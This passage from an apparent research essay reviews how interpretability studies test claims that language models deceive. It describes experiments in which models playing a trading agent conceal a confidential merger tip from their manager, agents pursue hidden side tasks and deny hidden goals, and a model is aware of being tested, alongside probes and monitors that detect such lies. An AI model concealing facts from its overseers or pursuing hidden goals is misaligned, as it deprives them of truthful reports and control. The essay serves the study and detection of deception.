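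The 30 remaining lies could have come from another route, a backup component, or incomplete removal of the mechanism. The 60 honest answers after induction could have occurred because lying also requires something else, or because the intervention was too weak.

### What counts as deception in the results

The researchers in this example also had to decide which answers were lies. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, argues that a false output, a preference for the false answer, sensitivity to the benefit of misleading someone, and the origin of the objective are four different things. The paper names four mistakes that researchers make when they infer too much from a model's behaviour:

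- Selection misattribution means assuming that the model preferred a false answer because it gave one. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so they sometimes give an answer that they rate as less likely. In questions about an equipment log, about one sampled answer in five was false wherever the sampling method allowed a false answer at all.
- Utility misattribution means treating a preference for a false answer as deception without showing that the benefit of misleading someone contributes to it. The model may simply be wrong.
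- Emergence misattribution means assuming that the model came up with a deceptive strategy that may have come from its prompt or training.
- Deferred commitment means treating a later report as evidence of an earlier decision. Suppose a model receives an instruction to choose a secret number and reply only "DONE". Every run is then in the same state, so no run can contain its own secret number. If someone later asks for the number, the model will still name one.

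Shkolnikov tested sensitivity to misleading someone in Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each model played Alpha, a trading system that had received a confidential tip about a merger and traded on it. Alpha's manager, Amy, then asked whether non-public information had reached it before the announcement. In one version of the prompt, Amy knew only what Alpha's report said. In the other, she already knew about the tip. The answer had no effect on the trading gains. Shkolnikov measured the preference for concealment before the model chose an answer:

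preference for concealment = P(concealing answer) / (P(concealing answer) + P(truthful answer))

It was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen when Amy did not know about the tip. The differences were 59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen when the question was worded so that "yes" was the truthful answer, but 8 points and 1 point when "no" was truthful.

These results show that what the prompt says about Amy's knowledge affects the models' preference. They are weaker evidence that the preference depends on whether an answer would mislead her. The version in which Amy knows also repeats the fact that Alpha heard about the merger early, and that repetition alone could make the truthful answer more likely. A follow-up experiment did not settle whether a change in Amy's beliefs explains the effect.

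A separate experiment examined where the strategy came from. Telling the models to describe the trade as the result of public analysis raised the preference for concealment by about 48 points in Gemma and 24 points in Qwen, compared with giving them only an objective and a reason to conceal. At least in this scenario, the models did not reliably arrive at the same strategy by themselves.

Researchers could also remove a candidate part of the model and test it on both versions of the Amy prompt. If concealment falls equally in both, the part may only make the model more likely to deny things. If concealment falls mainly when Amy doesn't know about the tip, the part is more likely to be specific to misleading her.

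### When a partial result is enough

Developers may not need to know the mechanism if they only want to control a behaviour or get a useful warning. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, cites the experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, in which steering was highly effective even though the researchers had a very incomplete understanding of the model. The best steering direction came from a single pair of prompts. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, argues that researchers should judge their methods by how well they perform on measurable tasks connected to safety goals.

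A warning system needs even less causal evidence, because it only has to detect the signal. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts and used them to catch agents pursuing hidden side tasks. The best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, against 97.7% for the best monitor that read only the agents' actions. In another test, two models denied having the same hidden goal, and only one of them was lying. The visible text was not enough to tell which, but a probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

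Whether such a probe is useful depends on how common lies are. If 100 of 100,000 denials were lies, it would catch 94 of them and raise about 3,000 false alarms. That could be acceptable if each alarm triggers a quick second check, but not if it shuts the system down. Hollinsworth and colleagues also limit their target to statements that the model believes are false, so their work doesn't cover a model that misleads people with true statements.

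*Causality is Key* objects that success on a test task is informative only if the method depends on something that also holds in the real task. For example, a deception probe that actually tracks obedience may work well until a model lies obediently. This objection is a good reason to test a method under the conditions where developers will use it, and to retest it when those conditions change, but it doesn't justify rejecting a tool that keeps passing such tests. Knowing the mechanism matters most when developers can't test the conditions in advance, such as when they want to predict how a future model will behave.

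### What a report should disclose

Missing details can make good studies impossible to compare. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave conflicting explanations of the same mechanism. A third paper found that both were partly right but that their methods made their results incomparable.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want every paper that makes a causal claim to list its assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would change if they were false. For patching, one assumption is that the patch doesn't activate a normally dormant parallel route. None of the ten papers they examined had a section for these assumptions. They also found none in a larger set of 30, but the people who checked those papers saw only abstracts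 and publication details, so they could have missed a section in the main text.

Lin and Liu acknowledge that such sections could become a formality, and Lan and colleagues warn against treating guidelines as proof of quality. A report on a deception mechanism should still disclose:

- which of the five claims it makes, and for which model and prompts
- what counts as deception, with separate counts of lies, honest answers, plain errors and incoherent answers
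- which part the researchers changed, where the new activations came from, and how far they moved the old ones
- the effects on both lying and honest runs, or a statement that one test is missing
- the results of rerunning the prompts without an intervention, and of controls such as shuffled labels
- how the researchers chose the part, the strength and the runs, and which results come from prompts they did not use for those choices
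- failed attempts and changes of plan
- the routes to deception that the experiment could not rule out, and a result that would make the researchers withdraw the claim
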